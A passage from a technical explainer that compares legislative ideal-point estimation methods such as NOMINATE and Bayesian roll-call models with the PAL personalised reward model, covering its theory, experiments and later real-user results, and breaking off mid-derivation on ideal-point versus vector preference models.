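The program estimates its parameters in turn, and each step is much easier than estimating everything at once. It first finds the best policy locations for the current legislator positions, then the best legislator positions for those policies, and then the best value of $b$ or $w$. It repeats this cycle until each set of estimates correlates at 0.99 or better with the set from the previous cycle. Clinton and Jackman, whose own method competes with NOMINATE, warn that the procedure may stop at a point that is not the best overall fit.

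NOMINATE also needs limits on its coordinates. If a legislator takes the most conservative side on every roll call, moving that legislator farther right always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. W-NOMINATE therefore keeps legislators within a circle of radius 1. By default, it also excludes legislators with fewer than 20 recorded votes and roll calls with a minority smaller than 2.5 per cent. Another rule keeps the legislators at either end of the line within 0.1 of their nearest neighbours. Clinton and Jackman call this rule ad hoc and suspect it is meant to make the results look plausible.

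Heckman and Snyder (1996), in *Linear Probability Models of the Demand for Attributes with an Empirical Application*, simplify the problem by assuming quadratic utility and a uniform distribution for the difference between the errors. The probability of a yea then rises linearly with position, and an analyst can find the positions by factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying variables that account for the correlations between legislators' votes. Clinton and colleagues use a closely related method. They subtract the row and column averages from the table of votes, compute the correlation between each pair of legislators' records, and take the main pattern in the correlations as the first dimension.

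| Method | Utility | Error in the difference | Probability curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and colleagues | Quadratic | Normal | Probit |
| NOMINATE | Bell-shaped | Logistic | Logit |
| Heckman and Snyder | Quadratic | Uniform | Straight line |

Factor analysis takes little computation, and both of the other methods use it to get starting values. It assumes that the difference between two independent errors is uniform, but Clinton and colleagues point out that no distribution the errors could both be drawn from would produce such a difference. The method also gives no standard errors. Heckman and Snyder found more dimensions in congressional voting than Poole and Rosenthal had.

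The quadratic model and NOMINATE both make the stronger assumption that errors are independent across legislators and roll calls. Poole and Rosenthal themselves gave reasons to doubt it. Errors would probably be related across a series of amendments on federal funding of abortion, and between two Democratic senators from Georgia. If party leaders pressure their members, the models may treat the effect as a difference in ideal points.

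### How well one dimension fits

Clinton and colleagues fitted their model to the 106th House of Representatives (1999–2000). The data covered 440 legislators, 1,073 non-unanimous roll calls and 444,326 individual votes. With a single dimension, the model classified 89.9 per cent of these votes correctly, counting a probability above 0.5 as a prediction of yea. A legislator's position mattered for most roll calls, as the 90 per cent interval for $\beta_j$ excluded zero for 1,007 of them. Of the other 66, only two had a vote closer than 60 to 40.

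The Bayesian method's positions correlated at 0.996 with W-NOMINATE's. They differed most for the most liberal Democrats, whom the Bayesian method spread out more because it kept many lopsided votes that W-NOMINATE dropped. W-NOMINATE used only 871 of the roll calls. A vote of 420 to 20 gives little information about most members, but it can distinguish the 20 from members with similar positions.

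High accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because many votes are easy to predict without knowing anyone's position. The figures that Poole and colleagues report for the 90th Senate (1967–68) imply that always guessing that a legislator will vote with the majority would be right about 70 per cent of the time.

| 90th Senate | Correct | Share of the rule's mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the majority side | about 70% | – |
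| One dimension | 80.45% | 35% |
| Two dimensions | 84.28% | 48% |

One dimension removes about a third of the mistakes, and two remove nearly half. The 89.9 per cent figure for the 106th House needs the same comparison, especially because it includes lopsided votes.

Classification accuracy also counts a prediction of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Poole and Rosenthal therefore report the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the votes actually cast, which falls sharply when some of those probabilities are close to zero. For the 90th Senate, it was 0.659 with one dimension and 0.706 with two, compared with 0.5 for a model that gives every vote a probability of 0.5.

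The pattern holds over a much longer period. Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, scaled the entire voting record from 1789 to 1985 and found one predominant dimension, with a weaker second one at times. Over the long run, NOMINATE is usually reported to classify 83 per cent of votes correctly with one dimension and 85 per cent with two. Everson and colleagues (2009), in *NOMINATE and American Political History*, report that NOMINATE scores correlate closely with those from the rival Bayesian method.

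All these figures describe votes that the researchers used to fit the model. Clinton and Jackman acknowledge that neither method can make out-of-sample predictions. A new bill has no $\alpha_j$ or $\beta_j$ until legislators have voted on it. A reward model, by contrast, has to score responses that nobody has compared yet, which it can do only because it computes the scores from the text.

### More votes, more parameters

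In one dimension, every legislator adds one parameter and every roll call adds two. With $n$ legislators, $m$ roll calls and $d$ dimensions, the quadratic model has

$$nd+m(d+1)$$

parameters. For the 106th House in one dimension this comes to 2,586.

| Legislature | Legislators | Roll calls | One dimension | Two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 1994–97 | 9 | 213 | 435 | 657 |
| 105th Senate | 100 | 534 | 1,168 | 1,802 |
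| 93rd House | 442 | 917 | 2,276 | 3,635 |
| Senate, 1789–1985 | 1,714 | 37,281 | 76,276 | 115,271 |

Another difficulty is that the number of parameters grows with the data. Maximum likelihood, the usual method, picks the parameter values that make the observed votes most probable, but the standard proof that its estimates approach the truth assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. Another thousand Supreme Court cases would give us more information about each of the nine justices, but they would also add 2,000 parameters, two per case, and we would still have only nine votes from which to estimate each pair. John Londregan showed in 2000 that maximum likelihood gives biased estimates unless there are many legislators as well as many roll calls, as Carroll (2023) reports in *Ideal Point Estimation*.

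Standard errors are also difficult to compute, because the usual calculation requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. For the 93rd House, that matrix has more than five million entries. Poole and Rosenthal instead treated the estimated roll-call parameters as if they were known exactly. They admitted that this was invalid, and it probably made the standard errors too small. Later versions of NOMINATE use a bootstrap, which simulates new votes from the fitted model, estimates the positions again, and measures how much they vary. Fifty repetitions for the 90th Senate took 61 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

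Clinton and colleagues used Bayesian estimation. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the votes. Combining it with the votes gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. This calculation is valid even when the number of votes is small. The posterior covers all the parameters jointly, so uncertainty about a roll call carries over into uncertainty about the legislators. A prior that makes enormous values implausible also keeps the estimates finite for legislators with extreme records.

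Nobody can write down this posterior in closed form, so a computer draws samples from it. The method exploits the fact that the problem would be easy if we knew part of the answer. The program starts from rough guesses and then repeats three steps:

1. For every vote, it draws a difference in utility that agrees with the vote, positive for a yea and negative for a nay.
2. For every roll call, it regresses these differences on the legislators' current positions and draws new values of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$.
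3. For every legislator, it runs the regression the other way round, with the roll-call parameters as known quantities, and draws a new ideal point.

After many rounds, the draws follow the posterior distribution. For a missing vote, the program draws the difference without restricting its sign. In 2004, running 150,000 rounds on the votes of the 106th House took 6.4 hours.

Researchers can use the samples to answer questions that they could not answer from separate standard errors. To find the median senator of the 106th Senate, Clinton and colleagues ranked the senators in every sample and counted how often each came 50th. Susan Collins did so in 98 per cent of samples. The 33rd senator matters because a president's veto survives if a third of the chamber supports it. Several senators had nearly the same position, so none had more than a 12 per cent probability of being 33rd, but the position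 of the 33rd senator was quite certain.

Bayesian estimation does not add information that the votes lack, and Clinton and Jackman concede that the prior can affect the results when the chamber is small, the votes are few or lopsided, or a legislator's record is extreme. A prior that looks vague can also be much vaguer than intended. If an analyst gives both the ideal points and the $\beta_j$ a prior variance of 25, then rescales the ideal points to a variance of 1, the prior variance of the rescaled $\beta_j$ becomes 625.

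Reward models avoid part of the growth in parameters because a new response adds none. But the model must still estimate a position for each new user, and most users supply far fewer comparisons than a member of Congress casts votes.

### Better standard errors and unusual votes

Recent work limits the growth in parameters without a fully Bayesian model. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats the roll-call parameters as random draws from one normal distribution and averages over them. In one dimension, this leaves one parameter per legislator plus three for the distribution, however many roll calls there are. For the 106th House, that would be 443 parameters instead of 2,586.

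The average has no exact formula, so the new method approximates it. In 1,000 simulated sets of votes, each with 400 legislators and 1,000 bills, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true position close to 95 per cent of the time for every legislator. Intervals from an earlier approximation were too narrow for the vast majority of legislators. The new standard errors nearly matched those from a bootstrap and took much less time to compute. The Bayesian method needed almost an hour even with 800 bills. But nobody has yet proved that the new estimates approach the truth as the data grow, and this simulation drew its roll-call parameters from a normal distribution, as the new method assumes.

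A precise estimate can still be wrong if some votes do not follow the model. Suppose a legislator on the far left votes against her own party's bill because it does not go far enough. She joins the Republicans on that vote, and the model moves her towards them. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *$\ell_0$-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, add a separate shift $\gamma_{ij}$ for every vote:

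$$P(\text{yea})=\Phi(\beta_jx_i-\alpha_j+\gamma_{ij}).$$

If every vote could have its own shift without penalty, the model could fit any voting record. The method therefore adds a fixed penalty for each nonzero shift, whatever its size. A vote's shift stays at zero unless the misfit exceeds a threshold. Above that threshold, the shift accounts for the entire misfit, and the vote no longer affects the estimate of the legislator's position.

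Seo and colleagues tested this on simulated votes modelled on the 112th Congress, with 395 legislators and 1,455 bills. They reversed 80 votes by each of four Democrats with extreme positions. The ordinary method then placed the four more than 0.6 too close to the centre, while the new method's errors stayed within 0.2. On real votes from the 116th House, the new method moved Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez from near the middle of the chamber to its left end.

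The method detects votes that fit badly but does not identify why. It could treat a sincere vote on an issue that has little to do with left and right the same way as a protest. The proof that the shifts do not make the positions ambiguous also assumes that fewer than half of the legislators, and fewer than half of the roll calls, have any shifts.

*pumBayes* (Shi, Rodriguez and Lei, 2025) provides software for models in which the probability of a yea can rise and then fall along the line, so the two ends of the chamber can vote together against the middle. In these models, a left-wing vote against a moderate bill counts as evidence that the legislator is far from the centre, rather than as an exception.

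## A reward model with users, responses and prototypes in one space

An ideal-point model of a legislature has to infer from votes both where the members stand and where each bill divides them. A reward model starts with more information, because a language model has already turned every response into an embedding. But distances between embeddings may not match what users care about. Two responses can be far apart because one is in verse and the other in prose, while the user cares only about length. A reward model based on ideal points therefore has to learn both which differences matter and where each user's ideal point lies.

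*PAL*, short for "pluralistic alignment", proposes a way to learn a reward model from comparisons. It combines Coombs's ideal points with metric learning, a branch of machine learning that infers a measure of distance from people's judgments. Daiwei Chen and three colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison released the paper as a preprint in 2024, and a revised version appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025.

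### Learning the distance along with the ideal point

Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, worked out the case of a single user. Each item has known features, such as the price and material of a shoe. If $e$ is the list of an item's features and $a$ is the user's ideal point, the squared distance between them is

$$(e-a)^\top M\,(e-a),$$

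where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that the method has to learn. The numbers on its diagonal set how much each feature counts. The other numbers let features interact, so the material that a buyer likes best can change with the price.

Xu and Davenport tested the method on 100 applicants to a doctoral programme at Georgia Tech. They assumed that the department preferred the 33 applicants with fellowships to the 33 others it admitted, and preferred both groups to the 34 it rejected, which gave 3,333 comparisons. The fitted ideal applicant scored 162.5 out of 170 on the quantitative admissions test and had a grade average of 4.06, above the scale's maximum of 4.0. No committee wants a lower test score for its own sake. Xu and Davenport suggest that criteria missing from the data caused the odd result, since many rejected applicants had better test scores than some fellowship holders. On a separate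 set of 88 ranked applicants, the method identified over 90 per cent of the top 22 using less than a fifth of the possible comparisons. A model of this kind can evidently rank people well even when its ideal point poorly describes what the judges want.

Learning the matrix takes many measurements. With $d$ features it has $d(d+1)/2$ separate entries, and the ideal point adds $d$ more unknowns. Ten features give 65 unknowns, so a single user would have to supply at least 65 measurements. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number each user must supply by giving all users the same matrix and letting only their ideal points differ. With 55 users, each needs to supply only 11 measurements, ten for the ideal point and one towards the matrix's 55 entries.

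This count assumes that each answer gives the exact difference between two squared distances. Real answers show only which item the user prefers, and users make mistakes. Canal and colleagues proved that even with such answers, once the number of users is at least proportional to $d$, the number of comparisons each user must make for good predictions grows roughly in proportion to $d$, rather than $d^2$ as it would for a user alone. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) studies the harder problem of learning the shared matrix when each user answers far fewer than $d$ questions.

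Canal and colleagues proved separately that the fitted matrix and ideal points approach the true ones as the data grow, assuming that the model is correct, the link function is known, and the items are numerous and varied. The number of different items must exceed $d(d+1)/2+d$. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a common size, this means more than 296,000 responses. If the matrix gives no weight to some direction, comparisons cannot determine the user's position along it, as Xu and Davenport also showed. This does not affect predictions, because that direction has no effect on choices.

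Canal and colleagues also tested the shared matrix on an existing dataset in which 48 people gave their preference between every pair of 37 colours. The colours had coordinates in a standard three-dimensional space, designed so that equal distances would look equally different. The learned distance predicted preferences markedly better than the standard one, and it depended mostly on lightness. So people weigh colour differences differently when they choose than when they judge similarity. This is a reason for caution about *PAL*'s description of its learned map as people's shared sense of similarity.

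The colour data also test whether everyone uses the same distance. With fewer than 20 comparisons per person, a shared matrix predicted slightly better than a separate one for each person. With many more comparisons, the separate matrices did better, which suggests that people weighed the coordinates slightly differently.

### Prototypes and the two versions of PAL

PAL replaces the matrix with a more flexible map $f$, usually a two-layer neural network, that takes an embedding and returns a position in the latent space. It also learns $K$ prototypes, $p_1,\dots,p_K$, and places user $i$ at a weighted average of them, with non-negative weights $w_{i1},\dots,w_{iK}$ that sum to one. With two prototypes, every user lies on the line segment between them, and with three, in the triangle they form. The latent space may have hundreds of dimensions, but before $f$ is applied, users can differ along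 at most $K-1$ independent directions.

In the version called PAL-A, the score is minus the squared distance to an ideal point:

$$s_i(e)=-\lVert f(e)-f(a_i)\rVert^2,\qquad a_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,p_k.$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the prompt and response together. PAL-A averages the prototypes and then passes the average through the map. The minus sign makes a higher score better. *PAL* omits the minus sign and calls the squared distance a reward, although a footnote in the preprint suggests thinking of the distance as a cost.

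A user's ideal point in PAL-A is the same for every prompt. PAL-B lets the user's preference depend on the prompt, so that someone can want jokes in a birthday message and none in a legal letter. It has a separate network $g_k$ for each prototype, which turns the prompt's embedding $q$ into a direction. The user's own preference vector is the weighted average of these directions, and the score is its inner product with the mapped response:

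$$s_i(e,q)=\langle f(e),\,z_i(q)\rangle,\qquad z_i(q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,g_k(q).$$

In this version, $e$ is the embedding of the response alone. The inner product multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the results, so for vectors of given lengths it is largest when they point the same way. The networks return vectors of length one, but an average of such vectors is usually shorter. If two prototypes point in opposite directions for some prompt, a user with half their weight on each has a preference vector of zero, and PAL-B predicts a 50% chance that they prefer either of any two responses.

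PAL-B therefore has no ideal point, or best position, even though the preprint presents it as a kind of ideal-point model. Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default. They found that PAL-A was competitive with it in most settings but might need extra engineering to train well.

### One prediction with two prototypes

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the map leaves every position unchanged. The prototypes are at (0, 0) and (3, 0). Response 1 is at (1, 0) and response 2 is at (2, 1). A user with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 has an ideal point at (1.5, 0). The squared distances to the two responses are

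$$(1-1.5)^2+(0-0)^2=0.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad(2-1.5)^2+(1-0)^2=1.25.$$

The difference is 1. With a logistic link function, the user picks response 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. Other weights give other predictions.

| User weights | Ideal point | Squared distance to response 1 | Squared distance to response 2 | Probability of picking response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | 5 | 0.98 |
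| 0.5 and 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 and 0.75 | (2.25, 0) | 1.56 | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| 0 and 1 | (3, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.12 |

Users at opposite ends of the segment disagree strongly, and users about two-thirds of the way along are indifferent between the two responses.

### Training the model and placing a new user

The training data consist of comparisons, each labelled with the user who made it. Training starts from random values for the networks, the prototypes and everybody's weights, and then repeats four steps:

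1. Draw a small batch of comparisons, which usually come from several users.
2. For each comparison, average the prototypes with that user's current weights.
3. Score both responses and compute a loss, which is large when the response that the user rejected has the higher score.
4. Adjust the networks, prototypes and weights slightly to reduce the loss.

A softmax function keeps the weights non-negative and makes them sum to one. All users' comparisons train the networks and prototypes, but a user's weights change only in response to that user's own comparisons. Training leaves the language model that supplies the embeddings fixed in the small version of the model, called Tiny, but changes it in the Large version. For a text experiment with the Large version, Chen and colleagues let the user weights change about 500 times as fast as the language model, so that users could move easily between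 groups early on. That run took about an hour on one consumer graphics card.

To place a new user, PAL fits only the weights to that user's comparisons and keeps everything else fixed. With two prototypes, only one number has to be fitted. In the example above, the log odds of picking response 1 are $4-6w_2$, where $w_2$ is the weight on the prototype at (3, 0). Suppose a new user compares ten pairs placed like this one and picks response 1 six times. The best-fitting weight makes the log odds equal to $\ln(6/4)$, or 0.41, which gives $w_2=0.60$.

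If the user picks response 2 all ten times, the fitted $w_2$ is 1, its upper limit. This limit avoids the infinite estimates that one-sided voting records can produce, but PAL's predicted probability that the user will pick response 2 is then only 0.88, however many times the user has picked it. A user who has made no comparisons can start with the average weights of the training users.

### The linear case and the roll-call model

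When the map is linear, simple algebra separates what all users share from what is personal. Let $f(e)=Fe$ for some matrix $F$, and let $M=F^\top F$, which makes the distance the same as Xu and Davenport's. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the embeddings of the two responses, $P$ for the matrix whose columns are the prototypes, and $w$ for the user's weights, so that the ideal point is $a=Pw$. With a logistic link function, the log odds of picking response 1 are

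$$(e_2-a)^\top M(e_2-a)-(e_1-a)^\top M(e_1-a).$$

The term $a^\top Ma$ cancels, as $x_i^2$ does in the roll-call model, which leaves

$$\underbrace{e_2^\top Me_2-e_1^\top Me_1}_{\text{the same for all users}}\;+\;\underbrace{2(e_1-e_2)^\top MP\,w}_{\text{linear in the user's weights}}.$$

In the example, $M$ is the identity matrix. The common part is $5-1=4$, and the personal part is $-6w_2$.

The roll-call model has the same form, since the probability of a yea depends on $\beta_jx_i-\alpha_j$, where $x_i$ is the legislator's position. The common part of PAL's formula corresponds to $-\alpha_j$, the coefficients on the user's weights to $\beta_j$, and the weights themselves to $x_i$. With two prototypes, users differ along one dimension, as legislators do in the simplest roll-call models.

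The roll-call model has a separate $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ for each bill, whereas PAL computes both coefficients from the observed embeddings, using the same $M$ and $P$ for every pair of responses. PAL can therefore place two users in the same space even if they have never judged the same pair.

Tying the coefficients to the embeddings also limits what PAL can represent. In a roll-call model, $\alpha_j$ can take whatever value fits the votes, so it can capture something that made a bill attractive to everyone but appears nowhere in its text. In PAL, neither part of the formula can represent a quality that users care about if the embedding does not record it.

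Because the weights sum to one, the log odds in the example, $4-6w_2$, can also be written as $4w_1-2w_2$. Here 4 and −2 are the log odds for users located at the first and second prototypes, so every other user's log odds are a weighted average of the two. This holds for any pair of responses in the linear case. It also holds for PAL-B with any networks, because the inner product is linear in the weights. It need not hold for PAL-A with a neural network, because the network can turn the straight line between the prototypes into a curve. The division into a common and a personal part is thus partly a choice about how to write the formula, and different prototypes can produce the same predictions.

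### How many comparisons each user must supply

Two theorems in *PAL* limit how much the fitted model's average loss can exceed that of the best model of the same form in the linear case. Both assume that the responses are random points on a sphere in $D$ dimensions, where $D$ is the length of the embedding. There are $N$ users, who each make $m$ comparisons, and $K$ prototypes, where $K$ is smaller than both $N$ and $D$.

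For new comparisons by the same users, the excess loss is, with high probability, at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+KD+KN}{Nm}}=\sqrt{\frac{D^2+KD}{Nm}+\frac{K}{m}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The fraction with $D^2$ is the cost of learning the map and the prototypes, which all $Nm$ comparisons help to pay. The fraction $K/m$ is the cost of learning one user's weights. When there are at least about $D^2$ users, the shared cost is small, and each user needs a number of comparisons proportional to $K$. Canal and colleagues' theorem requires a number proportional to $D$, because their users can have ideal points anywhere in the space. An embedding may have hundreds of dimensions, while $K$ can be as low as two.

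For people outside the training data, who also supply $m$ comparisons each, the corresponding limit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DK^2}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}.$$

More comparisons per person reduce only the term with $K/m$. The other term shrinks only when more people take part in training, which agrees with Barreto and colleagues' result for their reward features. As far as Chen and colleagues know, theirs is the first such limit for new users of an ideal-point model of AI preferences.

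The theorems explain how the savings arise, but not why PAL's own experiments succeeded. With an embedding of 768 numbers, $D^2$ is about 590,000 users, while the main text experiment trained on ten. For those numbers and two prototypes, the term that depends on $N$ is about 243, although the loss can never exceed 1. The theorems also cover only linear maps. They concern predictions, so they don't guarantee that a user's fitted weights are close to any true ones.

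### Summaries and a rule about length

The main text experiment used language-model summaries of Reddit posts. People had originally compared these summaries for quality, but an earlier team replaced their choices with ones based only on length. The team took the ten workers who had made the most comparisons and assigned the majority to always prefer the longer summary and the minority to always prefer the shorter one. This gave 20,969 comparisons for training and 4,921 for testing.

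To test PAL on new users, Chen and colleagues took 31 other workers and assigned a random 70 per cent of them a preference for longer summaries and the rest a preference for shorter ones. PAL had two prototypes and received ten comparisons from each new user before predicting that user's other comparisons.

The main competing method was a personalised form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The personalised form learns an additional representation for each user, while its clustered variant mixes five shared representations.

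| Model | Accuracy on training users | Accuracy on new users |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalised DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-A, Tiny | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| PAL-A, Large | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B, Tiny | 79.5% | about 75% |
| PAL-B, Large | 92.8% | 91.6% |

On the training users, PAL-B's lead over personalised DPO is only 1.7 points, and PAL-B's accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 1 point. PAL did use a much smaller language model, with about 350 million parameters against 6.7 billion. The lead on new users is large, but personalised DPO does not adapt to them and treats everyone outside the training data as the same generic user. The result therefore shows that ten comparisons from a new user are valuable, but it is much weaker evidence that prototypes use those comparisons better than another adaptive method would.

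With a single prototype, the Large versions reached only about 60 per cent on the training users, so nearly all the gain came from letting users differ. PAL-A, the version with a true ideal point, did clearly worse than the other version on new users. Using 100 comparisons from each new user instead of ten raised its accuracy only from 73.4 to 74.4 per cent. Since these comparisons affect only the user's weights, the problem probably lay in the map or the prototypes. The Tiny version of PAL-A did little better than chance with this language model but reached 73 per cent on training users with DistilBERT, whose embeddings may represent whole sentences better.

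The task is simple, because a program that counted words and stored whether each user likes long or short summaries would get almost every comparison right. Ten comparisons are more than enough to learn that preference. Barreto and colleagues set a harder test with artificial users who either liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, which allows 8,192 combinations of preferences. With ten comparisons from each new user, their model predicted about 70 per cent of choices correctly.

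### Pictures, filters and invented personas

Pick-a-Pic contains more than 500,000 choices that people made between two AI-generated images for the same prompt. Chen and colleagues gave PAL-B one prototype on these data, so it modelled every user as having the same preferences. They compared it with PickScore, a leading reward model for images with nearly a billion parameters. They trained only about six million parameters for PAL-B, on top of a fixed image model. After they removed test pairs that were also in PickScore's training or validation data, PAL-B predicted 70.0 per cent of the choices correctly and PickScore 68.0 per cent when both were trained on the same release of the data. This is good evidence that a small network on top of a fixed embedding can be enough, but it doesn't test personalisation.

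One prototype was enough because people rarely disagreed. Of the 12,487 training pairs labelled by different users, only 701 (5.6 per cent) received conflicting choices, and the validation and test sets had no conflicts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the data collectors' instructions, which told users what to look for. They make the same criticism of the original Reddit data, for which the researchers kept only labellers who agreed with them often enough. If a dataset's instructions tell everyone to judge by the same standard, a model fitted to it cannot capture how their own standards differ.

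They therefore added disagreement to Pick-a-Pic and called the result Pick-a-Filter. They divided 234 users into two equal groups and assigned one to prefer blue images and the other red. In half of the altered pairs, they applied a filter of the group's preferred colour to the image the user had chosen, and in the other half they applied a filter of the disliked colour to the rejected image. When they altered every pair, PAL-B predicted 95.2 per cent of choices by users from the training data, compared with 75.4 per cent for a reward model that ignored the user. That model could still use differences in quality between the original images, but the colours gave it little help because the two groups had opposite preferences.

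Another experiment used statements that Anthropic had written to fit particular personas, such as someone interested in art or in mathematics. Chen and colleagues created 10,000 artificial users for each of two to six personas, and each user agreed with exactly the statements that fitted their persona. If each user made enough comparisons, accuracy approached 100 per cent as the number of prototypes approached the number of personas. With more prototypes, however, a new user had to answer more questions.

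One simulation placed 100 users in a plane, each at one of three true prototypes, so the positions could be inspected directly. With one learned prototype, accuracy was 72 per cent and the prototype lay near the average of the true ones. With two, accuracy rose to 84 per cent, and one lay near a true prototype while the other lay between the remaining two. With three, accuracy reached 91 per cent and the learned prototypes were close to the true ones. In a related simulation, where users could lie anywhere between the prototypes, about 40 comparisons were enough to place new users almost as well as the training users.

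These constructed disagreements are useful because the right answer is known. They show that training can find a few groups when the groups exist, that a single reward fails badly in such cases, and that a few comparisons can place a new person once the space is learned well. Without such tests, a failure on real data would be hard to diagnose, because the training method might be at fault or the data might contain no stable disagreement.

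These experiments cannot show that real users come in a few types, or that most people are mixtures of those types. The artificial users in the Reddit and persona data never make mistakes or change their minds, and the number of prototypes in the successful runs matched the number of groups the researchers had put in. The disagreements were also about things that are easy to read from a text or an image. Zhang and colleagues found that length matters to real users, but more than half of the disagreements in their data had other causes. Under the Reddit rule, one group always prefers longer text and the other always prefers shorter text, so the experiment provides no evidence that anyone's liking peaks at an ideal length and then falls.

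### Users outside the prototypes, and results with real users

The main limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge is that, once training has fixed the prototypes, PAL cannot represent a new user who falls outside the region they span. By the weighted average derived above, if every prototype favours response 1 over response 2, then in the linear case and in PAL-B no choice of weights can produce a user who favours response 2. Suppose all the prototypes prefer polite responses and differ only over length. If a new user who likes blunt answers rejected a hundred polite ones, the model would still predict that the user prefers politeness. The fitted weights would instead reflect a length preference that happened to explain some of the choices, which would mislead anyone who read them as a description of the user.

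More prototypes would widen the region, but only in directions that the training users' comparisons reveal. Chen and colleagues suggest learning new prototypes as new users arrive, but leave this to future work. Barreto and colleagues' model restricts users less, because its weights can be negative and of any size. A new user can therefore dislike a quality that all the training users liked, as long as the model has a feature that represents it.

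Later results with real users are less favourable to PAL. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compared PAL with other methods on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and PRISM, a dataset that concentrates on values and controversial topics. Half of the users had supplied at most 7 comparisons in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. With a language model of 3 billion parameters, PAL predicted 60.6 per cent of choices on Chatbot Arena and 56.8 per cent on PRISM, while an ordinary reward model that ignored the user reached 69.0 and 61.7 per cent. However, Ryan and colleagues had changed PAL. They scored a response by its inner product with an ideal point that did not depend on the prompt, so the model had neither PAL-A's distance nor PAL-B's prompt-dependent preferences. They also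 used only two prototypes and kept the language model fixed, but fine-tuned the ordinary reward model on a larger, unfiltered set of comparisons. The results suggest that personalisation can help less than better training on everyone's data when each user supplies few comparisons, but they do not isolate the effect of the prototypes or test the ideal-point version.

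## Nearness or direction: two rival accounts of liking

When Ryan and colleagues tested PAL on real users, they scored each response by an inner product instead of a distance. This replaces one theory of preference with another. Under an inner product, the user has a preferred direction but no ideal point, so liking keeps rising as responses move further in that direction.

### A best length or a preferred direction

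Let $e$ be the position of a response. The ideal-point model gives user $i$ an ideal point $a_i$, and the vector model gives the user a preference vector $v_i$. The scores are

$$s_i(e)=-\lVert e-a_i\rVert^2\ \ \text{(ideal point)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_i(e)=\langle v_i,e\rangle\ \ \text{(vector)}.$$

If responses differ only in length $\ell$, the vector model's score is $w_i\ell$, so user $i$ always prefers the longer answer when $w_i$ is positive and the shorter one when it is negative.

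Suppose a user whose ideal length is 250 words can choose between answers of 100, 300 and 900 words. They like the 300-word answer best, then the 100-word answer, then the 900-word one. The vector model allows only two strict rankings, from longest to shortest and the reverse, so nobody can like the 300-word answer best. With more features, the same limit applies to any response whose position is an average of other responses' positions. Its score is the same average of their scores, so it can never be a user's sole favourite.

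Extra words also have different effects in the two models. If two answers have lengths $\ell_1<\ell_2$ and midpoint $m$, the log odds that the user picks the longer one are $w_i(\ell_2-\ell_1)$ in the vector model, so 100 extra words count the same whether the answers are short or long. In the ideal-point model, the log odds are $2(a_i-m)(\ell_2-\ell_1)$, as in Schönemann and Wang's formula, so extra words count for less as the midpoint rises toward the ideal length $a_i$ and count against the longer answer once the midpoint exceeds it.

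### What optimisation does with each reward

The two models can agree perfectly on the training data and still lead to very different systems. For example, if a user's ideal length is 300 words and every pair in the data has a midpoint of 200 words, the ideal-point log odds are $2(3-2)(\ell_2-\ell_1)$, with lengths measured in hundreds of words. A vector model with $w=2$ gives the same log odds. Both models therefore predict that the user picks a 250-word answer over a 150-word one with probability 0.88. More pairs with the same midpoint would not distinguish the models.

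Now suppose that a developer trains a language model on each reward, using the same idealised rule as before, with weights of $e^{\beta s}$. If the original lengths follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the new means are

$$\mu+\beta w\sigma^2\ \ \text{(vector)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\mu+2\beta\sigma^2a}{1+2\beta\sigma^2}\ \ \text{(ideal point)}.$$

The second is a weighted average of the original mean and the user's ideal, so it can never pass the ideal, while the first has no limit. The average lengths below assume an original mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50.

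| Strength of training, $\beta$ | Vector reward | Ideal-point reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 words | 200 words |
| 1 | 250 words | 233 words |
| 10 | 700 words | 283 words |
| 100 | 5,200 words | 298 words |

A user who wants 300 words is slightly better served by the vector reward at $\beta=1$ and much worse served at $\beta=10$. Something other than the reward has to limit length, such as a cap or the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the developer instead uses the vector reward to choose among several candidates, the longest gets the highest score.

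The ideal-point model can make the opposite mistake by placing the ideal level of accuracy inside the range of the training responses. Nobody prefers some factual errors to none, but such a reward would stop the system from improving past that level. If a user wants as much accuracy as possible, the fitted ideal point should move far outside that range, where the ideal-point model behaves almost like a vector model.

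### How one model turns into the other

Multiplying out the squared distance shows exactly how the two models differ:

$$-\lVert e-a_i\rVert^2=2\langle a_i,e\rangle-\lVert e\rVert^2-\lVert a_i\rVert^2.$$

The last term cancels in a comparison, as it does in the roll-call model and in PAL. The log odds that user $i$ picks response 1 over response 2 are then

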